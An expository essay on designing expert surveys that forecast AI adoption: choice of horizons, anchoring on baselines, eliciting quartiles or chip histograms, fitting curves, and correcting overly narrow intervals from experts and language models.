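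Economists have long used both rolling horizons and fixed dates. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists forecast the US economy for the current quarter and each of the next four, which are rolling horizons, and also for the current and following calendar years. Forecasts for the current year usually lie closer together in November than in February, because most of the year is over by then. Someone who compared the two rounds without allowing for the shorter horizon would mistake this narrowing for growing agreement about how the economy works.

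Using the same horizons in every survey round also allows a fair comparison of accuracy. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares human experts with language models at forecasting inflation, growth and unemployment, separately for each horizon and across many survey rounds. The models almost never beat the experts on long-term inflation, which a single score for all horizons would have hidden.

Fixed dates are better than rolling ones for seeing whether experts have changed their minds. If the median forecast for 2030 rises from 18% to 25% between surveys, the experts have changed their minds. The median for "two years from now" can rise just because the target date is later, and with something that grows as fast as AI use, it nearly always will. A panel that meets repeatedly should probably keep its fixed dates and add one rolling question.

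Analysts can also estimate a rolling forecast from forecasts for fixed dates. LEAP's medians for work hours are 8% for the end of 2027 and 18% for the end of 2030. A straight line between them gives 9.7% for the middle of 2028, and a constant growth rate gives 9.2%. The choice of method hardly matters here, but it would for dates further apart.

### The starting value

The 2.0% that LEAP's experts saw is the midpoint of the September 2024 range. The same question also included the June 2025 range, 1.3% to 5.4%, with 2.0% given as its average. The average of that range is 3.35%. An attentive expert would have noticed the mismatch but couldn't have known whether to trust the 2.0% or the range.

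People's estimates tend to stay near a number they have just seen, an effect known as *anchoring*. In the classic experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

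Expertise only partly protects against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale, in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), asked estate agents to inspect and value a real house, and varied the listing price in their information packs. Agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations, though few named it as one of their main considerations. Campbell and Sharpe, in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices* (2009), found that professional forecasts of monthly US economic statistics stay too close to the values of recent months. Their study was observational, but it is the closest of the three to a level question.

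Sarma and colleagues list anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys on AI. But a baseline is relevant to the forecast, unlike the random number from a spun wheel in the classic anchoring experiment. An expert who learns that the share is 4.1% rather than 2.0% should raise the forecast, but it is hard to know by how much. An expert who reasoned that AI use would grow ninefold by 2030 would raise the forecast from 18% to 37%, while one who started from the amount of office work AI could help with might not change it at all.

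The LEAP experts all saw the same baseline, so the size of its effect on their forecasts is unknown. The near-term answers suggest that it was not small. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, double the baseline they were shown, but according to the revised figures, AI use had already reached that level a year earlier.

The outdated baseline also makes any growth rate inferred from the survey ambiguous. The experts saw a baseline of 2.0%, so their forecast of 18% was a ninefold rise. Murphy and colleagues describe 18% as roughly four times the current level, which is right if the current level is 4.1%. Ninefold growth between September 2024 and the end of 2030 means doubling every two years, while fourfold growth over about the same period means doubling in nearly three. LEAP could find out which rate the experts believe by asking them again with the corrected figure, and could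 measure anchoring at the same time by showing a random half of them only the range.

Other people's forecasts can act as anchors too. Before asking what share of US electricity AI would use in 2030, LEAP gave its own estimate of 1.0% for 2024 and quoted Epoch AI's suggestion of about 10% by 2030. The median expert answered 7%. The experts may have reached 7% on their own, but their rough agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence because they had just read its number.

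The baseline sometimes changes while a survey is open, as it did for the Forecasting Research Institute's question about METR's task lengths. The published medians may therefore mix answers from people who knew different things. Recording when each person answered would let an analyst separate the answers given before and after the change.

### A complete question

A version of the work-hours question that deals with these problems might read as follows, for a survey at the start of 2027:

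> What percentage of the hours that employed people aged 18 to 64 work in the United States will generative AI assist in the fourth quarters of 2027, 2028 and 2030? For each date, give the values that the figure has a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of falling below. The figure covers time in which workers actively use generative AI for their job, as they report it in the Real-Time Population Survey, but not time in which an AI agent works unattended. The organizers will use the St. Louis Fed's series "Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted: Employed Adults", as the bank's website shows it on June 30 of the following year, and will ignore later changes. If the value for the second quarter of 2026 then differs from 6.3% by more than half a percentage point, they will scale 6.3% by the revised series' growth since that quarter. If the series ends or its method changes, they will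 commission a national survey of at least 5,000 adults, using the 2026 questions and calculation. If they can't do so within a year, they will cancel the question for that date. The series stood at 4.1% in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These are midpoints of wide ranges, such as 1.6% to 6.6% for late 2024.

All three dates fall in the same quarter because the bank doesn't adjust the series for seasonal patterns. The wait until June 30 allows for slow publication.

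The rule for revised past data protects experts who reasoned from the figure they saw. Suppose they saw 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, but in 2031 the series shows 7.9% for that quarter and 23.7% for the end of 2030. Because AI use has tripled in the revised series, the organizers would settle the question at three times 6.3%, or 18.9%. Any chance error in the 2026 figure carries through to the final answer, so the rule applies only to large revisions.

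## Getting a probability distribution from one expert

A carefully worded question about work hours can still get a useless answer. The expert may not know what a 25% quantile is, or may type three reasonable-looking numbers without considering what they imply. Statisticians have developed procedures to guard against this, mostly for medicine, food safety and engineering, where decisions often depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

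SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is one of the most common methods for eliciting a probability distribution. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed it for groups, but it needs only trivial changes for a single expert. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found that over half of the publications it included used some version of SHELF.

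### From training to a finished curve

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a SHELF workshop that O'Hagan ran in 2014. Five experts forecast how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035, a level question with a 21-year horizon. Each expert went through the early steps alone before they discussed their answers.

Training, a practice question and a review of the evidence took all morning, and work on the real question started at 14:15. The training matters because people who skip it often misunderstand the task. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to elicit distributions by email, it was clear from the answers that the experts either hadn't read the detailed instructions or hadn't fully understood them. The same could happen with an online panel such as LEAP.

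Next the experts reviewed a dossier of evidence, which they could add to beforehand. People give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, such as recent results or their own studies, and a dossier shows them the other evidence too. For work hours, the dossier might contain the St. Louis Fed's series, the wide ranges behind its midpoints, and data on how quickly offices adopted earlier software.

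Each expert then writes down plausible limits, a lowest and a highest value, and should be very surprised if the truth fell outside them. The facilitator running the session tests these limits with a thought experiment. Suppose an expert's upper limit for work hours in 2030 is 60%, and someone reports that the true figure turned out to be 62%. The limit is too low if the expert would believe the report, but it can stay if the expert would suspect a mistake.

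The experts gave a median and two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) only after this. An analyst can then fit a smooth curve to the answers and show it to the expert. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, recommends pointing out the curve's 5% and 95% quantiles and asking why the true value is unlikely to be below the first or above the second. An expert who can't think of a reason should change their answers.

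The choice of curve deserves as much discussion as the numbers. For the group's final answer, O'Hagan first fitted a symmetric curve but rejected it because the experts' judgments were lopsided. He then used a curve that started at −2%, which assigned zero probability to a larger fall in the illness rate. He pointed this out, and the experts decided they could ignore that possibility.

Eliciting a distribution takes time, though less for one expert than for a group. For *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) interviewed seven cancer specialists and asked each of them two questions in two formats. The interviews took 28 minutes on average. Arranging them took longer, with a median of 98 days between the invitation and the interview.

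### Quantiles, equal halves or chips

The simplest method is to ask for the quantiles directly: "Give a value that the share has a 25% chance of falling below." LEAP does this. The method needs no special software and gives every expert the same task, but it relies on the expert being comfortable with quantiles.

*Bisection* gets the same three numbers through comparisons, so the expert never has to judge what a 25% chance feels like. The expert first names a value that the share is equally likely to fall above or below, say 18%. The facilitator then asks the expert to suppose the share is below 18% and to split that range into two equally likely parts. If the expert is equally willing to bet £10 on a share below 9% or on a share between 9% and 18%, then 9% is the lower quartile. The expert splits the range above 18% in the same way to get the upper quartile.

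Dstl advises facilitators to ask for the "most likely" value at the first step, to avoid confusing people. This is a mistake for lopsided distributions, because the most likely value can be far from the median. In one of the curves fitted below, the median is 18% and the most likely value is about 9%.

In the *roulette* method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into bins, usually about ten, and the expert distributes chips among them. The expert can see the shape of the distribution while placing the chips. The European Food Safety Authority used 20 chips for its *Dietary reference values for sodium*, so each chip represented a 5% probability. With 20 chips, an expert who puts four on "10–15% of work hours" gives that range a 20% chance. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), Gore introduced the method in 1987.

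The strongest experimental result in favor of eliciting a histogram comes from Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), *Lay understanding of probability distributions*. They recruited 619 people online and showed them 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one at a time, over a minute. Participants then described what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. Some drew a histogram by placing 100 markers in ten bins, while others stated seven quantiles. Quantiles read off the histograms were wrong by 0.94 units on average and exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 2.09 units and 26% for the stated quantiles.

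That is a large difference, but the participants were describing numbers they had just seen, and forecasting AI use in 2030 involves much more than remembering frequencies. The bins also matched the ten possible answers exactly, whereas for work hours someone has to choose the bins.

*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) found a much smaller difference. In its experiment, 72 students, mostly undergraduates, played a game in which they treated simulated patients and saw how many recovered. They then gave a distribution for a pill's success rate, using bisection in some rounds and chips in others. The researchers controlled what each student saw, so they could calculate the distribution that the evidence justified.

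Neither method gave more accurate averages than the other. When the students had plenty of consistent evidence, their distributions were typically about four times as wide as they should have been, and even wider with bisection. When the evidence was sparse and erratic, the distributions were about half as wide as they should have been with either method. So the students hardly adjusted their uncertainty to the quality of their evidence, and changing the method barely helped. They preferred chips to bisection by 65% to 32%, and 43% found chips easy, compared with 24% for bisection.

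Experts can struggle with quartiles too. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that some experts in pilot sessions gave quartiles that implied U-shaped distributions, with the extremes more likely than the middle. The experts didn't believe these distributions when they reviewed them. Training helped but didn't solve the problem, which is partly why the team switched to chips.

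SHELF's own guidance nevertheless prefers quartiles, or *tertiles*, which split the range into three equally likely parts. O'Hagan gives two reasons. Experts placing chips in bins may try to make a nice shape instead of thinking about probabilities, and they tend to spread probability across whatever bins they see. He asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", and gave it 7.7% on average. The other group saw the same range split into two categories and gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but psychologists would expect a difference in this direction.

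*Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, conjectures that people dislike leaving gaps between their chips. A long, thin tail often needs gaps. If each chip represents 5%, for example, a probability of 1% per bin requires one chip every five bins. Someone who closes the gaps will either shorten the tail or make it too heavy.

Surveyors could also ask for the chance that the indicator exceeds each of several fixed values. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found this slightly more accurate and a little faster than asking for values at fixed probabilities, and most participants preferred it. But the listed values can anchor the answers. O'Hagan asked course participants for the chance that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the chance that it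 counted more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both.

Bisection is probably the best choice when a trained facilitator is present, because the facilitator can explain quartiles and challenge careless answers, and there are no bins to influence the expert. Chips are safer for experts who answer alone online. An organizer who uses chips should give every expert the same bins, extend the bins to 100% when the quantity is a share, and provide 100 chips so that experts can express a 1% chance.

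The clinicians in Grigore and colleagues' study rated chips as easier than a *hybrid* method, in which they named a lowest, a highest and a most likely value and then gave probabilities for four intervals within that range. But five of the seven would choose the hybrid method next time. One said that it was "making me think more, might be more accurate".

### Which quantiles, and in what order

In SHELF, experts give their lower and upper limits before their median, to reduce anchoring. The two limits act as anchors that pull in opposite directions. Bojke and colleagues also recommend this order, although they cite evidence that people's own medians bias them less as anchors than numbers from outside do. Keeping stray numbers out of the question may therefore matter more than the order.

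Protocols differ in which quantiles they use. In Roger Cooke's protocol, experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. O'Hagan thinks it unwise to rely on the outer two, because people don't distinguish well between "95% sure" and "almost certain". He asked course participants to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. These first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups.

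Quartiles avoid this problem, since an expert can find them by comparing equally likely ranges, but they describe only the middle of the distribution. LEAP's three quantiles leave a quarter of the probability below the lowest answer and a quarter above the highest, and don't show how far either quarter extends. An expert who sees a real chance that AI will assist most office work by 2030 and one who rules it out could both answer 9%, 18% and 28%. Their answers would then omit a difference that matters to anyone preparing for very rapid adoption.

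### Three curves for the same answers

Suppose a single expert gave those three numbers for 2030. They are in fact LEAP's panel medians, and possibly nobody gave all three. An analyst who wants the 95% quantile has to assume a shape for the expert's distribution.

The simplest is a normal curve centered on 18%. The quartiles are 9 points below the median and 10 above, so the average half-width is 9.5. In a normal curve each quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations from the median, so the standard deviation is 9.5 / 0.674 = 14.1 points. The 95% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median:

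18 + 1.645 × 14.1 ≈ 41%

A normal curve extends without limit in both directions, however, and this one puts about 10% of its probability below zero.

The analyst can prevent that by fitting the curve on the *log-odds* scale, which replaces a share p with ln(p / (1 − p)) and has no upper or lower limit. The three answers become −2.31, −1.52 and −0.94. The outer two are on average 0.685 from the middle one, which gives a standard deviation of 1.015 and a 95% quantile of −1.52 + 1.67 = 0.15. This converts back to a share of 54%.

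With a *lognormal* curve, the logarithm of the share is normally distributed, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication. The natural logarithms of the three quartiles are 2.20, 2.89 and 3.33. The outer two are on average 0.57 from the middle one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.84 and puts the 95% quantile of the share at 72%.

| Curve | Its quartiles | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance of more than half | Probability on impossible values |
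|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.5% and 27.5% | −5% | 41% | 1% | 10% (below zero) |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 10.0% and 30.3% | 4% | 54% | 7% | none |
| Lognormal | 10.2% and 31.7% | 4.5% | 72% | 11% | 2% (above 100%) |

The chance that AI assists more than half of all work hours is about ten times as high under the lognormal curve as under the normal one, although the expert's answers are the same.

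Of the three curves, the normal fits the expert's quartiles most closely, but it is also the most obviously wrong, because it gives some probability to values below zero. Software that picks the best fit automatically, as MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* offers to do, would still choose it. The analyst could cut off the part below zero and scale up the rest, but that would raise the median to nearly 20% and the lower quartile to almost 12%, away from the values the expert gave.

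Some of the disagreement comes from averaging the two half-widths, which makes the lognormal curve overshoot the upper quartile by almost four percentage points. An analyst who cares mainly about high values could match the median (18%) and upper quartile (28%) exactly and ignore the lower quartile (9%). The three curves' 95% quantiles would then be closer together, at 42%, 47% and 53%, but the chance of a value above 50% would still range from 1.5% to 6%.

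Other analysts have had the same difficulty. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) reports wider intervals from curves fitted to two of an expert's quantiles than from curves of the same family fitted to three. AI Impacts had a similar problem with its gamma curves.

Elicitors therefore need to ask experts about the tails. O'Hagan is right that experts judge tails badly, but if the questionnaire leaves them out, the person who picks the curve sets them instead. That person may know nothing about AI, so a rough answer from the expert is better.

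The surveyor can make the answer less rough in two ways. One is to ask for both an "almost sure" limit and a 95% quantile, which forces the expert to treat them as different. O'Hagan's taxi drivers moved their second answer in the right direction, though probably not far enough. The other is to name a threshold that matters and ask for the probability of crossing it, as in "What is the chance that AI assists more than half of work hours in 2030?" An answer of 10% would rule out the normal curve. The threshold may anchor the expert, but it can't affect the quartiles if the question comes last.

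The analyst should ask both questions before showing the expert any fitted curve. An expert will object to a 5% quantile of −5%, but 41%, 54% and 72% all look possible, and an expert who sees only one of them may accept it. With five or six points instead of three, the analyst can also join the points with a flexible curve, and the choice of distribution family matters much less.

### Signs of a misunderstood question

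Some answers show that the expert didn't understand the task. The clearest sign is *crossed quantiles*, such as a 25% quantile of 20% with a median of 15%, which no distribution can have. In Goldstein and Rothschild's study, only about 40% of the people who stated seven quantiles put them all in a possible order. They were online workers paid a flat fee, so a panel of AI experts should do better. Dropping the disordered answers made the average error much smaller, but it was still 26% larger than with drawn histograms. If an analyst instead sorts crossed answers into the right order, the numbers look fine even though the expert may have misread the question.

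Identical answers at every date are more ambiguous. An expert who gives quantiles of 9%, 18% and 28% for each of 2027, 2028 and 2030 may have copied the first row to save time. This explanation is more likely if the indicator has been growing quickly. By contrast, the median forecast for the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies could reasonably stay at two for years. Even then, the quantiles should usually be further apart for later dates.

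Some answers are impossible, such as a share above 100% or a record score lower than the existing record. A quantile outside the plausible limits the expert gave contradicts their own answers. An answer of 0.18 is possible, but the expert probably meant 18%. An expert who answers 25%, 50% and 75% may have entered the quantile labels instead of estimates.

The U-shaped distributions from the drug-development pilots are harder to spot because the numbers are in order. Suppose an expert sets limits of 0% and 60%, then gives 5%, 18% and 50% as the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. This puts a quarter of the probability on the 10 points above 50% and another quarter on the 32 points between 18% and 50%, so a share near 55% would be about three times as likely as one near 35%. The expert has probably read "25% and 75% quantiles" as "nearly the lowest and nearly the highest". A simple histogram of the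 answers would show the error.

Survey software can run all these checks while the expert is still taking the survey, and prompt them to review any answer that fails without suggesting a replacement. After the survey, an analyst can only delete the answer or guess what the expert meant.

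## Why experts' intervals are too narrow, and what widens them

Experts who pass every check that they understood the question can still give intervals that are too narrow. Psychologists call this *overprecision* and measure it by coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. When people give 90% intervals for facts such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half contain the true value, according to Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

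Professionals do better in their own fields, but their intervals still tend to be too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites an analysis of 90% intervals, roughly 5,000 of them, from experienced professionals in 27 studies. Average coverage was below 90% in every study, although the intervals were too wide on some questions.

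Whether intervals are too narrow also depends on their confidence level. Budescu and Du (2007) found that investors' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. LEAP's experts give 50% intervals, so they may be less overprecise than most laboratory studies would suggest.

### Producing an interval and judging one

Small changes in how people are asked for an interval affect how wide it is. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the true value. They asked others for two separate bounds, one with a 90% chance of being too low and one with a 90% chance of being too high. Both requests describe an 80% interval, but people who gave a single range were more overconfident. Some intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been. Asking for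 the bounds separately may help because people then search their memory twice, once for reasons the value could be low and once for reasons it could be high.

In 1999, Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson described a related contrast called *format dependence*. People are fairly realistic when they judge the probability of a stated claim, such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants". But the intervals they produce for Burma's population are usually far too narrow.

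Comparing a claim with an interval isn't quite fair, because the claim has one threshold and the interval has two. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) removed this difference by using the same intervals for both tasks. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals, at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels, for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 students judged how likely each of those intervals was to contain the true figure. They overstated the chance by about 10 percentage points on average, significantly less than the students who had produced the intervals. When they then produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

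### Small samples, anchors and helpful answers

Hansson and colleagues explain this by how few examples people remember. Someone asked about Burma might recall three other Asian countries and take the smallest and largest of their populations as the limits of a 100% interval. Line up all four countries by population. If nothing else is known about Burma, it is equally likely to be in any of the four places, and it lies inside the interval only if it is in one of the middle two. So the "100%" interval has a coverage of 50%. With n remembered examples, coverage is

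(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which reaches 90% only when n is 19. An expert who forecasts AI adoption by thinking of three earlier technologies has the same problem.

Judging a given interval is easier than producing one. A person can recall three countries, count how many have populations inside the interval, and be right on average, though each estimate is crude. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support in four experiments for the idea that people rely on small samples. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew were the least likely when asked directly. People could make such guesses if they recalled only a few cases, but probably wouldn't if they consulted everything they knew.

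Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and adjust too little from it when setting their limits. If so, asking for the interval before the best guess should help, and SHELF asks for limits first partly for this reason. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) found that the order made no difference to calibration. This counts against anchoring but doesn't rule it out, since people may form a best guess before they give the interval, even if nobody has asked for one.

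People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. An estimate that a journey will take "between 3 hours and 5 days" is almost certainly right, but it doesn't help anyone plan. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a blog post that Mandelkern co-wrote, cites an experiment in which people estimated how many of their own 90% intervals were correct. The average answer was six out of ten, so they didn't believe they had given 90% intervals. A preference for informative answers could also explain format dependence, because someone who judges another person's interval has no need to make it informative.

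People are also overprecise when they assign probabilities to fixed bins and earn money for accuracy, so a wish to be helpful can't be the whole explanation. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked 594 people about quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker in a named US city. The probability that participants gave to the bins they favored was, on average, about 10 percentage points too high. The researchers told about half of the participants the true median. The rest had to guess it and so should have spread their probability more widely, but their distributions were no wider.

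A later experiment in the same paper, with 960 people, shows that people barely allow for the chance that they picked the wrong category. One group picked the category they thought most common, such as a commute of 15 to 29 minutes, and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. Their average answer was 41%, but the true figure was 28%. Another group estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever it was. Their average answer was 42%, very close to the true 41%. The first group's answers should have been clearly lower than the second group's, because the first group could pick the wrong category.

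Those who felt unsure of their pick lowered their answers, but those who felt very confident gave higher answers than people who didn't have to pick. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average two kinds of uncertainty when they ought to combine them. For the share of work hours that AI assists, one kind is the scatter of the survey results around their trend, and the other is the chance that the expert has the trend wrong. Reminding experts how little they know won't help much if they don't know how far to widen the interval.

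### Quantities without an upper limit

Training compute (the number of calculations that go into training a model), revenue and cost can all change by large multiples. Suppose an AI company earns $25 billion a year, and an expert expects $100 billion in four years. The expert could describe the uncertainty in either of two ways:

| Description | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus half | $50 billion | $150 billion |
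| Within a factor of two | $50 billion | $200 billion |

The expert's central forecast is two doublings. "Within a factor of two" runs from $50 billion to $200 billion, or one to three doublings, so it allows for one doubling fewer or more than forecast. "Plus or minus half" also allows for one doubling fewer, but for only 0.6 of a doubling more.

Suppose an expert's real belief is a lognormal curve with an 80% interval from $50 billion to $200 billion. The chance of more than $150 billion is then about 23%. If the expert writes "$50 billion to $150 billion" out of habit, that interval contains only 67% of their probability instead of 80%, and the missing 13 percentage points are all on the high side.

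Units have a similar effect. If an expert expects AI to do a task for $1 and adds and subtracts half, the interval is $0.50 to $1.50. If the survey asks for tasks per dollar instead, the same habit gives 0.5 to 1.5 tasks, or $0.67 to $2 per task. "Within a factor of two" gives $0.50 to $2 per task whichever unit the survey uses. Powers of ten can make a wide interval look narrow. For example, training compute "between 10^27 and 10^29" spans a factor of 100.

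On a linear answer scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and on a logarithmic scale they stand for equal ratios. The choice can move the median as well as the width. To see the extreme case, imagine an expert with no idea about future revenue who gives each of ten bins a 10% chance:

| Bins | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion wide, from zero to $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $100–900 billion |
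| Each twice as wide as the last, from $1 billion to $1,024 billion | $32 billion | $2–512 billion |

Real experts know more than that, but people tend to spread probability over whatever bins they see, so the experts' answers will move somewhat in the same direction.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), in which people forecast a day's high temperature in Washington, DC, using bins that covered 100 or 200 degrees Fahrenheit. The layout of the bins changed the width of the intervals but not how close their midpoints were to the truth. When the bins were all 10 degrees wide, doubling the total range barely changed the average interval width (33.4 and 33.5 degrees). So the size of the bins seems to matter more than the range they cover. The layout could shift the median much more in forecasts of AI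 revenue, however, because most people already know roughly how warm a city gets.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, bins of equal ratio are better, and the top bin should have no upper limit. It would also help to show each answer as a multiple of today's value. Haran and colleagues describe a scale that excluded the actual outcome, an online calculator for home buyers from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. It rejected any forecast of falling prices, but by early 2010 average prices had at one point been falling by 12% a year.

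### Forecasts of COVID-19

Epidemics also grow by multiplication. In April 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 UK experts (mainly statisticians, disease modelers and clinicians) and 2,086 members of the UK public for four forecasts about the end of that year. Each person gave a best estimate and a 75% interval.

| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' coverage | Public's coverage |
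|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were more accurate and less overprecise than even the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test. But *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts often give narrower intervals as well as better estimates, which leaves them about as overprecise as novices.

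The median expert forecast of infections was 4 million. An interval of plus or minus half that figure runs from 2 to 6 million and misses the outcome, while an interval of a factor of two either way runs from 2 to 8 million and includes it. For deaths, even a factor of two would have been too narrow.

The survey was informal, with experts recruited through social media and given little incentive for accuracy. All four outcomes also came from one pandemic, so a single surprise could make nearly everyone wrong at once. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* reported that only 3 of 18 US experts gave 80% intervals containing the true number of cases in March 2020. It at first said that about 14 should have, but corrected this because experts who answer the same question tend to make the same errors, so even a well-calibrated group will sometimes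 be wrong together.

Longer-range forecasts from US experts did better. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the experts' combined 90% interval for deaths in 2020 contained the outcome in all five surveys that included the question. But the intervals were very wide, with upper bounds between 517,000 and 1.7 million.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to let experts choose their own confidence level. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step question. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how likely the interval is to contain the truth. In the last step, the expert judges an interval rather than producing one. Across three studies of 21, 24 and 34 health experts and ecologists, 80% intervals from this method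 contained the truth 68.1% of the time. The advantage over asking for an 80% interval directly was 0.61 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

The analyst also has to convert the intervals to a common confidence level. Suppose the revenue expert gives a 60% interval of $50–200 billion, with a best guess of $100 billion. Assuming a normal curve, an 80% interval is 1.52 times as wide as a 60% one. Stretching each side of the interval around the best guess by that factor gives $24–252 billion on a linear scale and $35–287 billion on a logarithmic one, so the analyst has to choose a scale here too.

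Another remedy is to make people consider every possible value. In Haran and colleagues' version, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), people give a probability to each bin in the full range of values, and the researchers calculate a 90% interval from the answers. In one experiment, 103 people forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead in three formats. SPIES intervals contained the outcome 88% of the time, compared with 74% both for direct 90% intervals and for intervals whose bounds were stated separately. When 116 other people forecast the temperature in Washington, SPIES intervals contained the outcome 74% of the time and direct intervals 29%.

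These are large gains, but each experiment asked about one city's weather on similar days, which makes the coverage figures less reliable. The midpoints were no more accurate, so the extra coverage did not come from better knowledge. Soll and colleagues also used bins and still found clear overprecision. In Bojke and colleagues' experiment, students placed chips in bins and gave distributions that were far too wide when their evidence was good, so bins probably widen intervals even when they are already wide enough.

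In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make repeated choices in a computer program instead of stating bounds, and the program calculates the range their choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments that compared it with eight direct methods, it greatly reduced overconfidence and made best guesses more accurate. It takes more questions per forecast, which is a real drawback for a panel that makes several forecasts at a time.

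Practice with feedback works when the feedback is quick, clear and plentiful, as it is for weather forecasters. Experts on AI rarely get such feedback, but a panel could include questions about the next few months and, each time the answers come in, show its members how often their intervals contained the true value.

If experts can't widen their own intervals, an analyst can do it for them. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) proposed a statistical model for this in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*. In the simplest version, the analyst widens the intervals by the factor that would have given the right coverage in the past. If a panel's 80% intervals have covered 68% of outcomes and its errors follow a normal curve, the intervals need to be about 29% wider. The experts in the COVID-19 survey would have needed intervals twice as wide, but applying a correction from one pandemic to anything else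 would be rash.

Developers of forecasting software also use past errors to adjust intervals, but with far more data. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of energy forecasting methods, found that the coverage of one standard method's 80% intervals was too low by a median of 49 percentage points. The researchers then held back the latest 15% of the training data, measured the errors on it and shifted the quantiles to match. An analyst working with a panel of AI experts has few resolved forecasts to learn from, and the experts' future errors may not resemble their past ones. If the panel's intervals have consistently been too narrow, widening them modestly is still better than leaving them unchanged. For revenue or compute, the analyst should widen them on a logarithmic scale.

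### Language models' intervals

Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, and let them search older articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals covered the most outcomes, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's covered the fewest, at 61.5%.

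Coverage was worse for large numbers. Most models' coverage exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko scored the intervals on a log scale, so the low scores for large numbers don't just reflect their size. This suggests that forecasts of revenue or compute in raw units may also have poor coverage.

Naming the confidence level raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1's.

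Some of the benchmark's questions hardly require forecasting. One is how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they had settled in 2024. The paper also has no human answers to the same questions, so we can't tell from it whether experts would do better. Newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones from the same company, and companies have released stronger models since.

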